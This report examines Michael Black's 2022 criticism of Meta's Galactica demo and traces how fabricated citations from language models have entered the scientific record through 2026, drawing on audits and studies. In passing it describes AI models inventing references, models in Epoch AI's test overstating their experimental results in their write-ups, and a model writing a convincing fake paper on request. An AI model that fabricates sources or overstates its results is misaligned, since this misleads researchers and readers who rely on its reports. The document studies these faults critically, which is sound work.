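# Michael J. Black's November 2022 criticism of Meta's Galactica language model

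## The Galactica demo and what Michael Black reported after testing it

In November 2022, Meta put a demo of Galactica, a family of language models for science, online. Michael J. Black, a computer vision researcher, tried it on topics from his own field and posted a Twitter thread calling it dangerous. Meta took the demo down within days. Many scientists attacked or mocked Galactica that week. This report focuses on Black's thread because he made predictions in it that later evidence can test, above all that text like Galactica's would get into real papers and that other researchers would then cite it.

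Black is a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen, Germany, where he works on 3D models of the human body and on ways to recover people's shape, movement and clothing from photographs and video. He said in a December 2022 tweet, listed on the recommendation site upcarta, that he had written over 300 scientific papers. *ICON* (Xiu, Yang and colleagues, 2022), which Black co-authored, describes a method for learning a clothed 3D avatar from ordinary 2D images, and he later asked Galactica about this problem.

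### What Galactica was

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next token, usually a word or part of a word, and can therefore write text. *Galactic dreams, encyclopedic reality* (JPxG, Cuerden and colleagues, 2022), an article in the newspaper of Wikipedia's editors, gives an example. If a user types that Richard Nixon decided to invade Canada "because", the program will supply reasons for the invasion without checking whether it took place.

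A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The file of these numbers is called the model weights, and anyone who has it can run the model without its maker's web page. Galactica came in five sizes, from 125 million to 120 billion parameters, according to AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*.

Galactica differed from other large models of its time mainly in its training text. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022), the paper Meta published with the model, describes a corpus of 106 billion tokens. About 48 million scientific papers supplied 88 billion of them, or 83 percent. Most of the rest was computer code, reference works and databases of things like compounds and proteins, and only about 1 percent came from a filtered web crawl. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 and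 Google's PaLM used corpora of at least 300 billion tokens. Taylor and colleagues presented the smaller corpus as an advantage, since they had chosen its sources and knew what was in it.

Taylor and colleagues wanted to address information overload in science. In May 2022, they note, researchers submitted an average of 516 papers a day to the preprint server arXiv alone. A search engine can point readers to documents, but people still have to write the literature reviews and encyclopedia articles that organise them, and that labour is expensive. Taylor and colleagues proposed that a language model could write such texts itself. They wrote that Galactica "can store, combine and reason about scientific knowledge", and they expected such models to become the next interface between people and science.

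They backed the claim with test scores. Galactica scored 68.2 percent on recall of equations, against 49.0 percent for the latest GPT-3, and 20.4 percent on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, against 8.8 percent for PaLM. These were strong results for 2022, but the tasks had known right answers. Black examined what the demo offered, which was articles of several paragraphs written on request, and good scores on those tasks don't establish whether such articles are true.

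Taylor and colleagues marked every citation in Galactica's training text so that a user could give the model a passage and have it predict which work to cite. They report that these predictions improved as the model grew and that they beat purpose-built search methods. They also used Galactica to recommend missing citations for their own paper. They acknowledge that a model which stores information in its weights may blend separate facts together, and they call the result hallucination, the field's word for a made-up statement presented as fact. Black's complaint came to centre on one kind of hallucination, the fabricated citation, which refers to a work that does not exist, often under the name of a real researcher.

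### What the demo invited people to do

The demo was a text box on a public website. The site included the heading "Our mission: Organize science", according to Hanna and Bender, two critics of AI marketing who read it aloud on their podcast. Papers with Code, the platform that built Galactica with Meta's AI researchers, launched it with a tweet that The Next Web reproduced. The tweet said Galactica could summarise academic literature, solve mathematics problems, write wiki articles and scientific code, and annotate molecules and proteins. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* reports that visitors could ask for a wiki entry, a literature review or a research paper on nearly any subject.

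Black is known only to have typed in topics and read the output, which was ordinary use of the demo. Ernest Davis, a professor at New York University, made this point in an exchange that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Galactica* quotes. He wrote that if Galactica's creators did not want people to submit titles for wiki articles, the home page should not have invited them to.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, promised still more. On the day of the launch he tweeted that a user could type in a text and Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything", which gave readers good reason to expect that the references would be real. The statistician Andrew Gelman's blog post *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work* (2022) includes the tweet in a quotation from MIT Technology Review. LeCun was more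 careful in another tweet, where he said that Galactica would not write papers automatically but would "greatly reduce your cognitive load" while you wrote them. That tweet led Jill Walker Rettberg to the demo, which she tried and wrote about on her blog jill/txt. She asked about feminist and posthumanist research on machine vision and got no references at all.

Meta put a warning in fine print on every output, which AI Business quotes: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The site also had a section on limitations. A year later, in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison (2023) posted on his blog, Galactica's lead author said that the demo had four disclaimers about hallucination and that the team had released a base model "without checks". A base model is one that has had no further training after its initial training on text.

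The demo also had a crude filter. Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, found that queries for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, according to Vice's *Facebook Pulls Its New AI for Science Because It's Broken and Terrible*. Other users got the demo to write instructions for a fertiliser bomb, according to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days*, an article on the news site Voicebot.

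### Black's thread

Black posted his thread between the launch and 17 November, when The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022) quoted it. Its wording is on record mainly through the press. AI Business, The Decoder, Vice and Analytics India Magazine's *Why Meta Took Down its ‘Hallucinating’ AI Model Galactica?* printed parts of it that overlap a good deal, but none gives the whole thread or the number of tweets in it.

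Black began by saying he had asked Galactica about subjects he knew and was troubled by the answers. In all cases, he wrote, they were "wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative". He thought this was dangerous.

In his first example, Black asked Galactica about estimating realistic 3D human avatars in clothing from a single image or video. It cited a paper and a GitHub code repository that did not exist. It credited both to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Reality Labs, which is part of Meta, the company that built Galactica. The invented repository made the reference more convincing, because readers in this field usually expect a link to code to lead to something they can download and run.

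In the second example, Galactica similarly gave Black the abstract of a nonexistent paper credited to a real researcher, Thiemo Alldieck of Google. AI Business, which has the fullest account of both cases, does not give the request that led to the abstract.

Black argued that because Galactica's text is grammatical and feels real, it "will slip into real scientific submissions", where it will be hard to detect and will influence how people think. He called the output pseudo-science, by which he meant text that has the form of scientific writing but does not come from scientific work. This is narrower than the usual sense, which includes astrology. A program has reproduced the statistical properties of how scientists write, but nobody has measured or tested anything. "Grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science", he wrote, adding that readers would struggle to tell the two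 apart. In the tweet of 3 December that upcarta lists, he called it a misconception that doing science and writing about it are separate activities and that a machine could take over the writing.

Black then turned to the scientific record, the published papers and citations that later research relies on. He predicted an era of "deep scientific fakes" in which Alldieck and Pumarola would receive citations for papers they had not written, and authors of real papers would copy those citations. "What a mess this will be", he wrote. It would take only one careless author to paste a fabricated citation into a manuscript, but for the citation to spread, other authors would have to cite the work without opening it.

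Black also said that a notice about possible hallucinations was not enough, because Pandora's box was open and "we won't be able to stuff the text back in". People using the demo would see the notice, but the danger he described was to those who would later come across the text in a submission or a reference list, with no warning attached.

Black's closing tweet praised the project's ambition and cautioned against the hype around it. According to The Decoder's paraphrase, he considered Galactica an interesting research project, but not an accelerator for science or even a useful writing aid, and he expected it to distort research. JPxG and colleagues report that he also advised people who want to do science to "stick with Wikipedia". The Decoder includes a sarcastic remark by Black as well, but doesn't make clear whether it was part of the thread. He wrote that if there are to be fake papers,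 there might as well be fake reviews of them, and fake letters of reference for fake academics at fake universities, after which he could retire.

It is hard to say how much testing Black did. Hot Air's *Meta's new AI model immediately produces racist, inaccurate scientific papers* (2022) mentions "a series of requests" and Vice a variety of cases, but the press accounts describe only two in any detail, and the subject of the request is known for only one of them. "In all cases" therefore refers to a small sample of unknown size that Black chose himself, and is not an error rate. Others who asked about things they knew had more mixed results. Julian Togelius of New York University tweeted that Galactica's summaries of his own work ranged from hilariously wrong to mostly correct, Analytics India Magazine reports. Tariq Desai, a data scientist, told the same magazine that the model invented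 research on whether HIV causes AIDS but was useful for exploring mathematics.

The two documented cases are still good evidence that Galactica was "wrong." Anyone can check whether a paper exists, and Black knew the researchers' field well enough to notice when one did not. The cases are weaker evidence about the technical content of Galactica's answers, since the reports do not cover whether the methods in the invented abstract would have worked.

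The evidence for Black's criticism concerns fabricated citations. The press accounts of his thread contain hardly anything to illustrate his claim that Galactica was "biased." Examples of bias from that week come from other users. Gizmodo, for instance, describes an output falsely claiming that Black people have no language of their own. Michael Black may have meant a different kind of bias, such as a lopsided picture of who did what in a research field, but this is unclear from the quotations.

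### Release and withdrawal

Meta released Galactica on Tuesday, 15 November 2022. Vice reported that Meta took the demo down early on Thursday, 17 November. Papers with Code announced on Twitter that day that it had "paused the demo for now" and thanked the community for its feedback.

Accounts differ on how long the demo lasted. Fortune (2023), VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica, the doomed model launched two weeks before* (2023) and most later retellings give three days. Gizmodo and the machine learning researcher Andrew Ng, in his letter *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, write that Meta paused it two days after the launch. The dates are hardly in dispute. The demo was online from the 15th to the 17th, which is two days of elapsed time but includes three calendar days.

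Only the demo was taken down. According to the announcement, the models remained available to researchers who wanted to learn more or reproduce the paper's results. Access was wider in practice. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* noted that anyone could still use the code. The disclaimers had been on the demo's pages, so someone who ran the weights on a private machine would get the model's output without them.

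## Text that sounds right and is wrong

Black said that Galactica's answers were false, and he also objected to how it produced them. In a tweet that Vice quotes, he described the output as "authoritative-sounding science that isn't grounded in the scientific method". The two complaints call for different evidence. A better model could give fewer false answers, but the second complaint would hold even if every sentence were true.

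### Error, fraud and bias

Pseudo-science in Black's sense differs from honest error. A chemist who misreads an instrument and publishes the wrong melting point still measured a sample, so another chemist can repeat the measurement and find the mistake. If Galactica had written the same wrong figure, there would have been no measurement to repeat.

Fraudulent papers also lack the underlying work, but fraud requires intent. A scientist who invents data knows it is invented and wants readers to think it is real. Galactica had no intent to deceive, and people who passed on its text might have believed it themselves. It would be fraud only if someone submitted a reference they knew was fake.

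A text can be biased without containing a false sentence. Taylor and colleagues compared the works Galactica predicted as citations with those that authors actually cited, and found that the smaller models favoured popular papers. This bias shrank as the models grew, but some of it remained in the largest one. A reference list biased in this way can consist entirely of real papers. The Conversation points to another bias, towards certainty and positive results, in the published papers that Galactica learned from.

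### Why fluent writing misleads

Readers cannot check most of what they read, so they partly judge it by its style. This used to work fairly well in science, because it takes years to learn to use a field's terms correctly, and people who have spent those years usually know the subject. A language model picks up the style from text alone, so readers can no longer infer from the style that a text is backed by knowledge.

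In the published debate *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025), Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West argue that people make sense of text by reflex, which makes it hard for them to evaluate what a model writes. They think a synthetic manuscript is hardest to recognise when someone reads it quickly or comes from outside the field.

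Other people's tests of Galactica fit Black's account. The two researchers who wrote The Conversation's article asked it to explain concepts from their own fields, and it used the right buzzwords but mixed up the details of related algorithms. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI, had it write an encyclopedia article about him, which he could check better than most readers. According to The Decoder, he judged 85 percent of the information to be false, though plausibly phrased.

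The article in The Conversation concluded that a summary only an expert can check is useless as an explanation. This goes a little too far, because some faults are easy to find, such as a nonexistent paper or an equation that fails when a student puts numbers into it. But a reader has to understand two algorithms to notice that an explanation has mixed them up, and a student who asks for the explanation presumably doesn't understand both.

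### How Galactica produced a reference

In *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*, Andrew Ng traced the problem to how developers train language models. Training adjusts a model until it gives high probability to the text in its training set. Ng noted that a model that makes up facts can do well by this measure, which does not distinguish true statements from merely plausible ones.

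In Galactica's training text, Taylor and colleagues wrote each citation as the cited work's title and an author's surname between two markers. For example, a sentence that mentioned long short-term memory, a type of neural network, continued with the opening marker, "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter" and the closing marker. Galactica learned to predict this sequence token by token, like any other text.

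Galactica wrote references the same way it wrote other text, by predicting each token from the ones before it. Where a citation was likely, it produced an opening marker, then a title, a surname and a closing marker. It never looked anything up in a list of papers.

Predicting a title token by token usually worked for a famous paper, because the title had occurred so often in training that the most likely tokens reproduced it. On a narrower topic, many words could plausibly come next, and choosing among them could produce a title that no paper has. Galactica predicted the surname in the same way. This would explain why it credited its invented works on human avatars to Pumarola and Alldieck, whose names a model could easily have learned to associate with the subject.

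Taylor and colleagues also tried identifying each paper by an alphanumeric code, but they used titles because these gave more accurate citations. They noted that smaller models were more prone to hallucinate titles. They saw a strong case for retrieval, in which a model fetches documents from a database as it writes, but left it for later because they wanted to see how well the model could do with its weights alone. They also called for a layer to verify what a language model writes and described it as critical for production use, but Meta then opened the demo to the public without one.

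### What the Galactica paper measured

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica's citations on three sets of examples. In the first, the 120-billion-parameter model had to name the paper that introduced a given machine learning method or dataset, and it was right in 51.9 percent of 644 cases. In the second, which covered 110 concepts from other fields, it was right 69.1 percent of the time. The third set contained 1,869 passages from papers held back from training, each ending just before a citation, and the model named the cited work in 36.6 percent of them. The best search systems in the comparison scored 30.9, 17.3 and 8.2 percent on the three sets.

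These scores do not show what Galactica's wrong answers were like. Galactica could answer with a paper that did not exist, which a search system cannot do because it chooses from an index of existing papers.

If Galactica wrote a paragraph with five citations and did as well as it had on the third set, an average of 5 × 0.366, or about 1.8, would match the authors' own choices. If the five were independent, the chance that all of them matched would be 0.366⁵, or about 0.7 percent, and the chance that none did would be 0.634⁵, or about 10 percent. They probably would not be independent, since all the citations in a paragraph on a well-known topic are easier to predict. Paragraphs with five matches or with none would therefore be more common than these percentages, but the average would still be 1.8.

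Galactica's score of 36.6 percent is compatible with any share of invented papers from zero to 63.4 percent. Authors who need a reference for a standard method can often choose among several suitable papers, and the test accepts only the one they picked. When Galactica missed, it may have named another suitable paper, a real but irrelevant one, or one that did not exist.

The paper also reports a low score on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test of 817 questions about health, law, finance and other subjects. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for OPT, an earlier Meta model, and 19 percent for BLOOM, another open model. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that they had selected their training text carefully, so bad data could not be the only reason language models do poorly on this test. This was awkward for a project that presented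 its selected corpus as an advantage. However, TruthfulQA does not test scientific writing, so its scores are little evidence of how accurate the articles Black asked for were.

### Fabricated references in current models

Models still invent references when they have to supply them from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. The task resembles Galactica's third citation test, but the study checked only whether the suggested paper existed, not whether it was the one originally cited. The models fabricated 55.4 percent of the references, and the five models released in 2026 fabricated 35.3 percent.

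The task may have been unusually hard, because 50 of the 69 passages came from published papers in which the missing reference had itself been fabricated. But *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) also found high rates of invented references across ten models, from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. Such errors also occur outside tests. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contain 146,932 hallucinated citations.

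Models fabricate far fewer references when they choose from records in front of them. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) gave models a set of real papers and required them to cite from it. In the first round, at most 1.2 percent of any model's citations matched none of the records, and five of the eleven models made no such error. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of 0.36 percent here, compared with the 56.8 percent above. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 0.09 percent, whereas Topaz and colleagues found that it fabricated 21.3 percent of the references it supplied from memory. The tasks differ, so the size of the gap is only a rough guide, but a gap is what one would expect if fabrication comes mainly from predicting a reference without looking it up, as Galactica did.

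Web search helps less reliably, because the model has to find a suitable paper and then copy its details correctly. *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (Hell, Vovk and colleagues, 2026) tested three search-equipped systems from mid-2025 on gathering literature for eight research projects. Of the references, 3 percent were fabricated and another 64 percent were real papers with at least one wrong detail, such as the year, an author or a link. The researchers found no errors of either kind when they repeated one project with ChatGPT Pro 5.5.

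Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, looked at web addresses instead. They counted an address as hallucinated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, ten systems hallucinated 3 to 13 percent of the addresses they cited. For four OpenAI models, the archive had no copy of any dead address, which suggests that the models made those addresses up rather than copying them from search results. This may also help explain why *GhostCite* (2026), which measured invalid-citation rates of 14 to 95 percent across 13 models, found no consistent benefit from online search.

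Rao and colleagues also built a simple version of the verification the Galactica team had called for. Their tool, 83 lines of Python, checks whether an address works and whether the archive has a copy. When three models could use it to correct their own answers, the share of dead addresses fell below 1 percent for each, including a drop from 16.0 to 0.6 percent for GPT-5.1. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, called the tool but kept giving addresses the tool had flagged. The tool also cannot check whether a working page supports the claim that cites it.

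Vladimir Gubailovsky's *AI models no longer invent references, but flatter more and more* (in Russian) reports a more optimistic result from a Stanford study, that the newest models hardly ever cite nonexistent works. This is plausible for models that can search, but the figures of Topaz and colleagues show that it is not true of every recent model working from memory.

The errors that remain are often harder to see than the ones Black found. In the biomedical test, even when a model named a real paper and gave a working identifier, it listed the authors correctly only 51.7 percent of the time. Typically it gave the correct first author and invented the others. Black could expose a nonexistent paper by searching for it, but a reader who searches for one of these papers will find it and may not check the other names.

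Some models have also begun to decline requests when they cannot give reliable bibliographic information. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for 52.1 percent of the requests in the same test. This bears directly on Black's complaint that Galactica sounded authoritative whether or not it was right. But only two of the 26 models declined often, so most still gave readers no sign that their information might be unreliable.

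### Writing about science and doing it

On 1 December 2022, two weeks after the Galactica demo closed and a day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Black tested the new chatbot on his own field. It misattributed SMPL, a 3D model of the human body that his group had developed. As with Galactica's mistakes, an expert could spot this one at once, but most other people would have accepted it.

His tweet of 3 December against separating science from writing was part of a thread arguing that writing and thinking are inseparable. If he is right, scientists who have a machine write their papers lose part of the research. Bender, Bergstrom and West similarly write that researchers formulate, organise and refine their ideas by writing, and that automating writing so that scientists can get on with "doing science" rests on a false division.

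They also object that a language model writes a literature review in the wrong order. A scholar reads papers and derives claims from them, whereas the model first produces a claim and then predicts which citations might accompany similar text. Galactica did work this way, predicting each reference from the preceding words. Even a real and relevant citation would therefore not have been the source of the sentence it appeared to support. The objection is weaker against a system that retrieves papers before it writes, provided that it draws its claims from them.

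Eric Schulz and five colleagues take the opposite side in the same debate. They compare language models to knowledgeable research assistants, who do good work but make mistakes, and point out that humans also err, plagiarise and fabricate. They see no need for new rules because scientists already have a duty to check what they publish, whatever its source. They had GPT-4 write the first draft of their contribution from their meeting notes.

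That draft is a fair counterexample to the strongest reading of Black's claim, since the authors had worked out their position before the machine wrote any prose. But it doesn't show that they lost nothing by skipping the first draft. Their argument also relies on authors checking the text, which is hard when fluent writing hides the faults.

Black is right that grammatical science writing is not the same as doing science. In mathematics, though, a language model can now do more than the writing. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Other AI-found proofs from 2026 have versions that a computer can check step by step.

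These results are not pseudo-science in Black's sense. A proof contains the reasoning that establishes its conclusion, so mathematicians can check it without trusting the author or the style. Most sciences lack this check, because a paper about an experiment describes events in a laboratory or on a computer, and readers cannot tell from the text alone whether they happened as described.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of this second kind of research, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen, and gave them thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to do it. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Unlike Galactica, the models had results from real experiments to report, but their write-ups overstated those results.

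## The prediction that fake papers and citations would enter the scientific record

Black predicted that researchers would put generated text into real submissions and that reviewers would fail to notice. Scientists would then get credit for papers they did not write, later authors would copy the false citations, and readers would come to believe things nobody had shown. Vice quotes him as saying that Galactica "could usher in an era of deep scientific fakes". The phrase plays on "deepfake", a synthetic image or video of a real person doing something they never did. A deep scientific fake similarly presents a real scientist as the author of work they never did.

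### Fabricated references in published papers

Fabricated references are the easiest part of the prediction to test. The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 comes from the broadest audit so far. Yin and five colleagues took 111 million references from three preprint servers, which post manuscripts before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. They searched scholarly databases for each cited title. Such searches miss some real works, for example because a title is garbled, so the researchers used the failure rate from before ChatGPT as a baseline and counted only the excess.

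By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.39 percent of references on arXiv, 0.27 percent in PubMed Central, and 1.91 percent on SSRN, a server for social science, law and the humanities. The total for 2025 assumes that the trend continued to the end of the year.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led another large audit, which The Lancet published in May 2026. His team confirmed individual fakes instead of estimating an excess, and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), about one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

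Both audits found steep growth, but Yin's estimate of the level is about 27 times Topaz's. The PubMed Central papers in Yin's sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27 percent means roughly 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Method probably explains much of the gap. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), Topaz's team verified only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the standard identifiers for papers, and an invented paper is less likely to have one. Yin's method may overcount, because it attributes to language models anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022.

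AI researchers have made the same mistake. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) checked all the papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one hallucinated citation. Rao and colleagues note that the share of such papers rose from 0.28 percent in 2024 to 2.59 percent in 2025.

Estimates of how many papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, contain fabricated citations vary with the definition. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted in 2025 and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them (1.1 percent). In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found that about one in twenty papers from the same year had at least two "likely hallucinated" references. Their count includes real titles with substantially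 wrong author lists, whereas GPTZero's covers only cases that its staff confirmed by hand.

Checking by hand matters because software raises many false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI, of which 939 at first seemed not to exist. Nearly all turned out to be text-extraction errors or broken links, and only about 48 of the 939 (5.1 percent) looked invented. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) began with 464 suspicious references in computing education research and could confirm only 30 as hallucinated, all in the most recent papers.

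Black was therefore right that generated text would get into real papers, although none of these studies traces a fake to Galactica. Fabricated references are still usually below 1 percent of the total. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Topaz's team suggests that the delay reflects the time journals take to publish. That can't be the whole explanation, because preprints appear much sooner and their rate of fabricated references rose sharply at the same time. Yin and colleagues suspect that the cause was the AI search tools and research assistants that arrived in that period, which write citations automatically.

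### What reviewers and software catch

Black also said the text would be hard to detect, and reviewers have missed many fake references. Three to five reviewers had read each of the 53 NeurIPS papers. Yin and colleagues traced 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions and found that 85.3 percent of the hallucinated references remained. They also estimate that 78.8 percent of nonexistent citations get past arXiv's moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists.

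Reviewers seem to concentrate on a paper's methods and argument and rarely check that every cited work exists, as Tay (2025) explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. The checker that Russinovich and colleagues built costs about four cents a paper, so fabricated citations, the fault Black documented best, are among the easier faults to catch.

False findings are harder to catch than fake references, and they can appear in a paper whose references are all real. In April 2026 a researcher at the University of Virginia got Claude Opus 4.6 to write a paper claiming to use gene activity in single cells to work out how proteins fold. The premise is absurd, because the amount of RNA a cell makes does not reveal the shape of the resulting protein. *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026) describes the result, which had professional figures, a theorem and 35 citations.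 The cited papers were all real, but none was relevant to the claim it was meant to support, so a program that only checks whether references exist would have passed the paper.

The same model did better as a reviewer. In a fresh chat, it recommended a "strong reject" and explained why the paper's premise was wrong. This is encouraging, but a deliberately absurd paper is an easy test, and the experiment doesn't show how often such a reviewer would reject sound work.

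### Credit for papers nobody wrote

The closest match to Black's scenario came seven months after his thread, in June 2023, when a preprint about millipedes appeared on the server Preprints.org. Henrik Enghoff, a millipede specialist at the Natural History Museum of Denmark, received an automatic email saying that the preprint cited him. He found that it credited him with two papers that did not exist. A colleague looked up five of its references at random, and all five were fictitious. The server withdrew the preprint and blacklisted its authors, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher blacklists authors after preprint cites made-up studies*.

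Two months later the corresponding author, who had reportedly admitted using ChatGPT, posted a revised version on another server without the invented Enghoff papers. Retraction Watch's *Withdrawn AI-written preprint on millipedes resurfaces, causing alarm* (2023) reports that another specialist found most of the remaining references were fictitious.

Enghoff's experience is only partly typical. Yin and colleagues found that the names in hallucinated references were 22.2 percent less likely than other cited names to match a real researcher's profile. The researchers who did match had 68.8 percent more publications than those named in comparable real citations, so false credit that reaches real people tends to go to those who have already published a lot.

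Some fakes are whole articles. Diomidis Spinellis, a computer scientist in Athens, discovered that a journal had published one under his name and affiliation in December 2023. He attributes such articles to unscrupulous publishers using generative AI. Unlike a false citation, which may flatter a scientist, a fake article makes them seem responsible for claims they never made.

### Whether false citations spread

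The "mess" Black predicted depends on authors citing papers they have not opened, which many already did. Tay cites a 2003 estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that only about 20 percent of authors who cite a paper have read it.

Tay, a librarian, also describes a nonexistent paper that had 43 citations in Google Scholar. When Google Scholar can't match a reference to any document, it may create an entry from the reference alone. The entry has a title and a citation count, and a careless author can take it as proof that the paper exists. The free version of ChatGPT made a similar mistake when Tay asked it to find the paper. It responded that the paper was real and pointed to a web page that only cited it.

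The fake citation in this example may not have originated with a language model. Some of the papers citing the nonexistent work are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT was released, although Tay warns that they come from poor sources whose dates may be wrong.

Yin and colleagues found a growing number of references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as references in other papers. Topaz said that other papers were already citing some of the fabricated works in his audit, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. But two papers can share a fake reference without one copying it from the other, because both authors may have asked a language model about the same subject.

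Yin's audit could also miss the most widely cited fake references, because it counted a title as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing it. The copying Black predicted probably does happen, but its rate is unknown.

### Effects on what readers believe

Black's claim that the text would "influence how people think" has the least evidence behind it. Leif Moritz, the specialist who examined the second millipede preprint, worried that its invented references made millipedes look like worse crop pests than they are, which could mislead policymakers. That is plausible, but nobody has shown that any policymaker was misled.

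The harm a fabricated reference does depends on its role in the paper. In Topaz's audit, 91 percent of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, and removing one from an introduction may leave the results intact. But in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the team checked were fabricated, so a surgeon who relied on it would have had far less evidence than its reference list suggested.

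Replacing fake references with real ones does not show whether a paper is right. In a 2026 case covered by Retraction Watch, an author submitted a new list of 25 real sources and said all the paper's claims remained unchanged. The claims may have been right all along, but the author may also have looked for sources to fit them.

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, considers wholly invented citations the "tip of the iceberg". He told Retraction Watch (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026) that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations are a bigger problem, and that researchers are far from being able to detect them.

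Mass-produced papers can do damage even when their data and references are real. Median Watch's *Research integrity is locked into an arms race with agentic AI slop* estimates that such papers outnumber legitimate research by ten to one for some open datasets. The Scientist's *Fake authors, real citations* describes almost the reverse of what Black feared. Someone posted reworded copies of real articles under the names of invented authors, apparently to raise the citation counts of the works the copies cited.

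### Benefits and older problems

Text written with AI can be true. A researcher who struggles with English can use a language model to clearly describe an experiment they have done. Scientific American's *How Language-Generation AIs Could Transform Science* suggested that publishers could build software to help researchers in non-English-speaking countries improve their prose.

*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, Science, 2025) reported that scientists who adopted these models also produced a third to a half more papers. Paper counts don't show how much of this work was good science. Yin's audit, which shares several authors with that study, found that researchers who cited hallucinated works had increased their output faster than comparable researchers. It also found more hallucinated references in papers whose wording suggested heavier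 AI use.

Fake papers and bad references existed before language models. In 2005, MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that generates gibberish computer science papers. In 2014, the publishers IEEE and Springer removed more than 120 SCIgen papers from their websites. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may account for some of the fabricated references in Topaz's audit. Reviews of medical journals have found errors in about a quarter of references.

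These older problems do not explain the recent rise. Paper mills and careless authors were already active before late 2022, but the share of unmatched references in Yin's data was fairly stable until then. Much of the increase came after LeCun said in 2024 that scientific publishing had not been harmed.

### Black's remedy and the rules of 2026

On 22 November 2022, five days after Meta took the demo down, Black posted another thread calling for new ethics rules to protect public trust in science. An essay on the website of his institute, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, proposes one such rule. The essay is unsigned, so it is not certain that Black wrote it. It is also undated, but it discusses ChatGPT, so it must be later than his thread.

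The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes computing research, defines plagiarism as misrepresenting another person's writing or creative work as one's own. The essay proposes extending this definition to the work of "another human or machine". It argues that copying from a machine harms science, even though the machine loses nothing, because scientists need to know where an idea came from and what evidence supports it, and universities need to know what a candidate for promotion contributed.

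Authors would treat a machine's help like a person's. They would acknowledge a useful chat with ChatGPT, put its wording in quotation marks, and cite its ideas, with the date, as personal communications. Grammar correction would usually need no credit. The essay says there is "no clean way" to have a machine write a whole paper, because ethical ghostwriting requires making the ghostwriter a co-author or naming them openly. A machine can't take on an author's responsibilities, but the essay doesn't explain why naming it openly would not be enough.

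The proposal could be awkward for the researchers who gain most from language tools. Someone who writes a paper in Chinese and translates it with AI would post the original publicly and cite it in the English version, along with the translation tool. The essay concedes that journals would probably not allow this.

A plagiarism rule would also do little about fabricated citations. An author could credit ChatGPT for every sentence it wrote and still cite a paper that does not exist. The rules that arXiv clarified in May 2026 do cover this, because they make authors responsible for everything in a paper, however they produced it. Authors may use language models, but arXiv bans them for a year if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check the output, according to a statement by Thomas Dietterich, chair of arXiv's computer science section, that FlowingData (2026)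 reproduces. CERN Courier (2026) lists hallucinated references as an example of such evidence, along with a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

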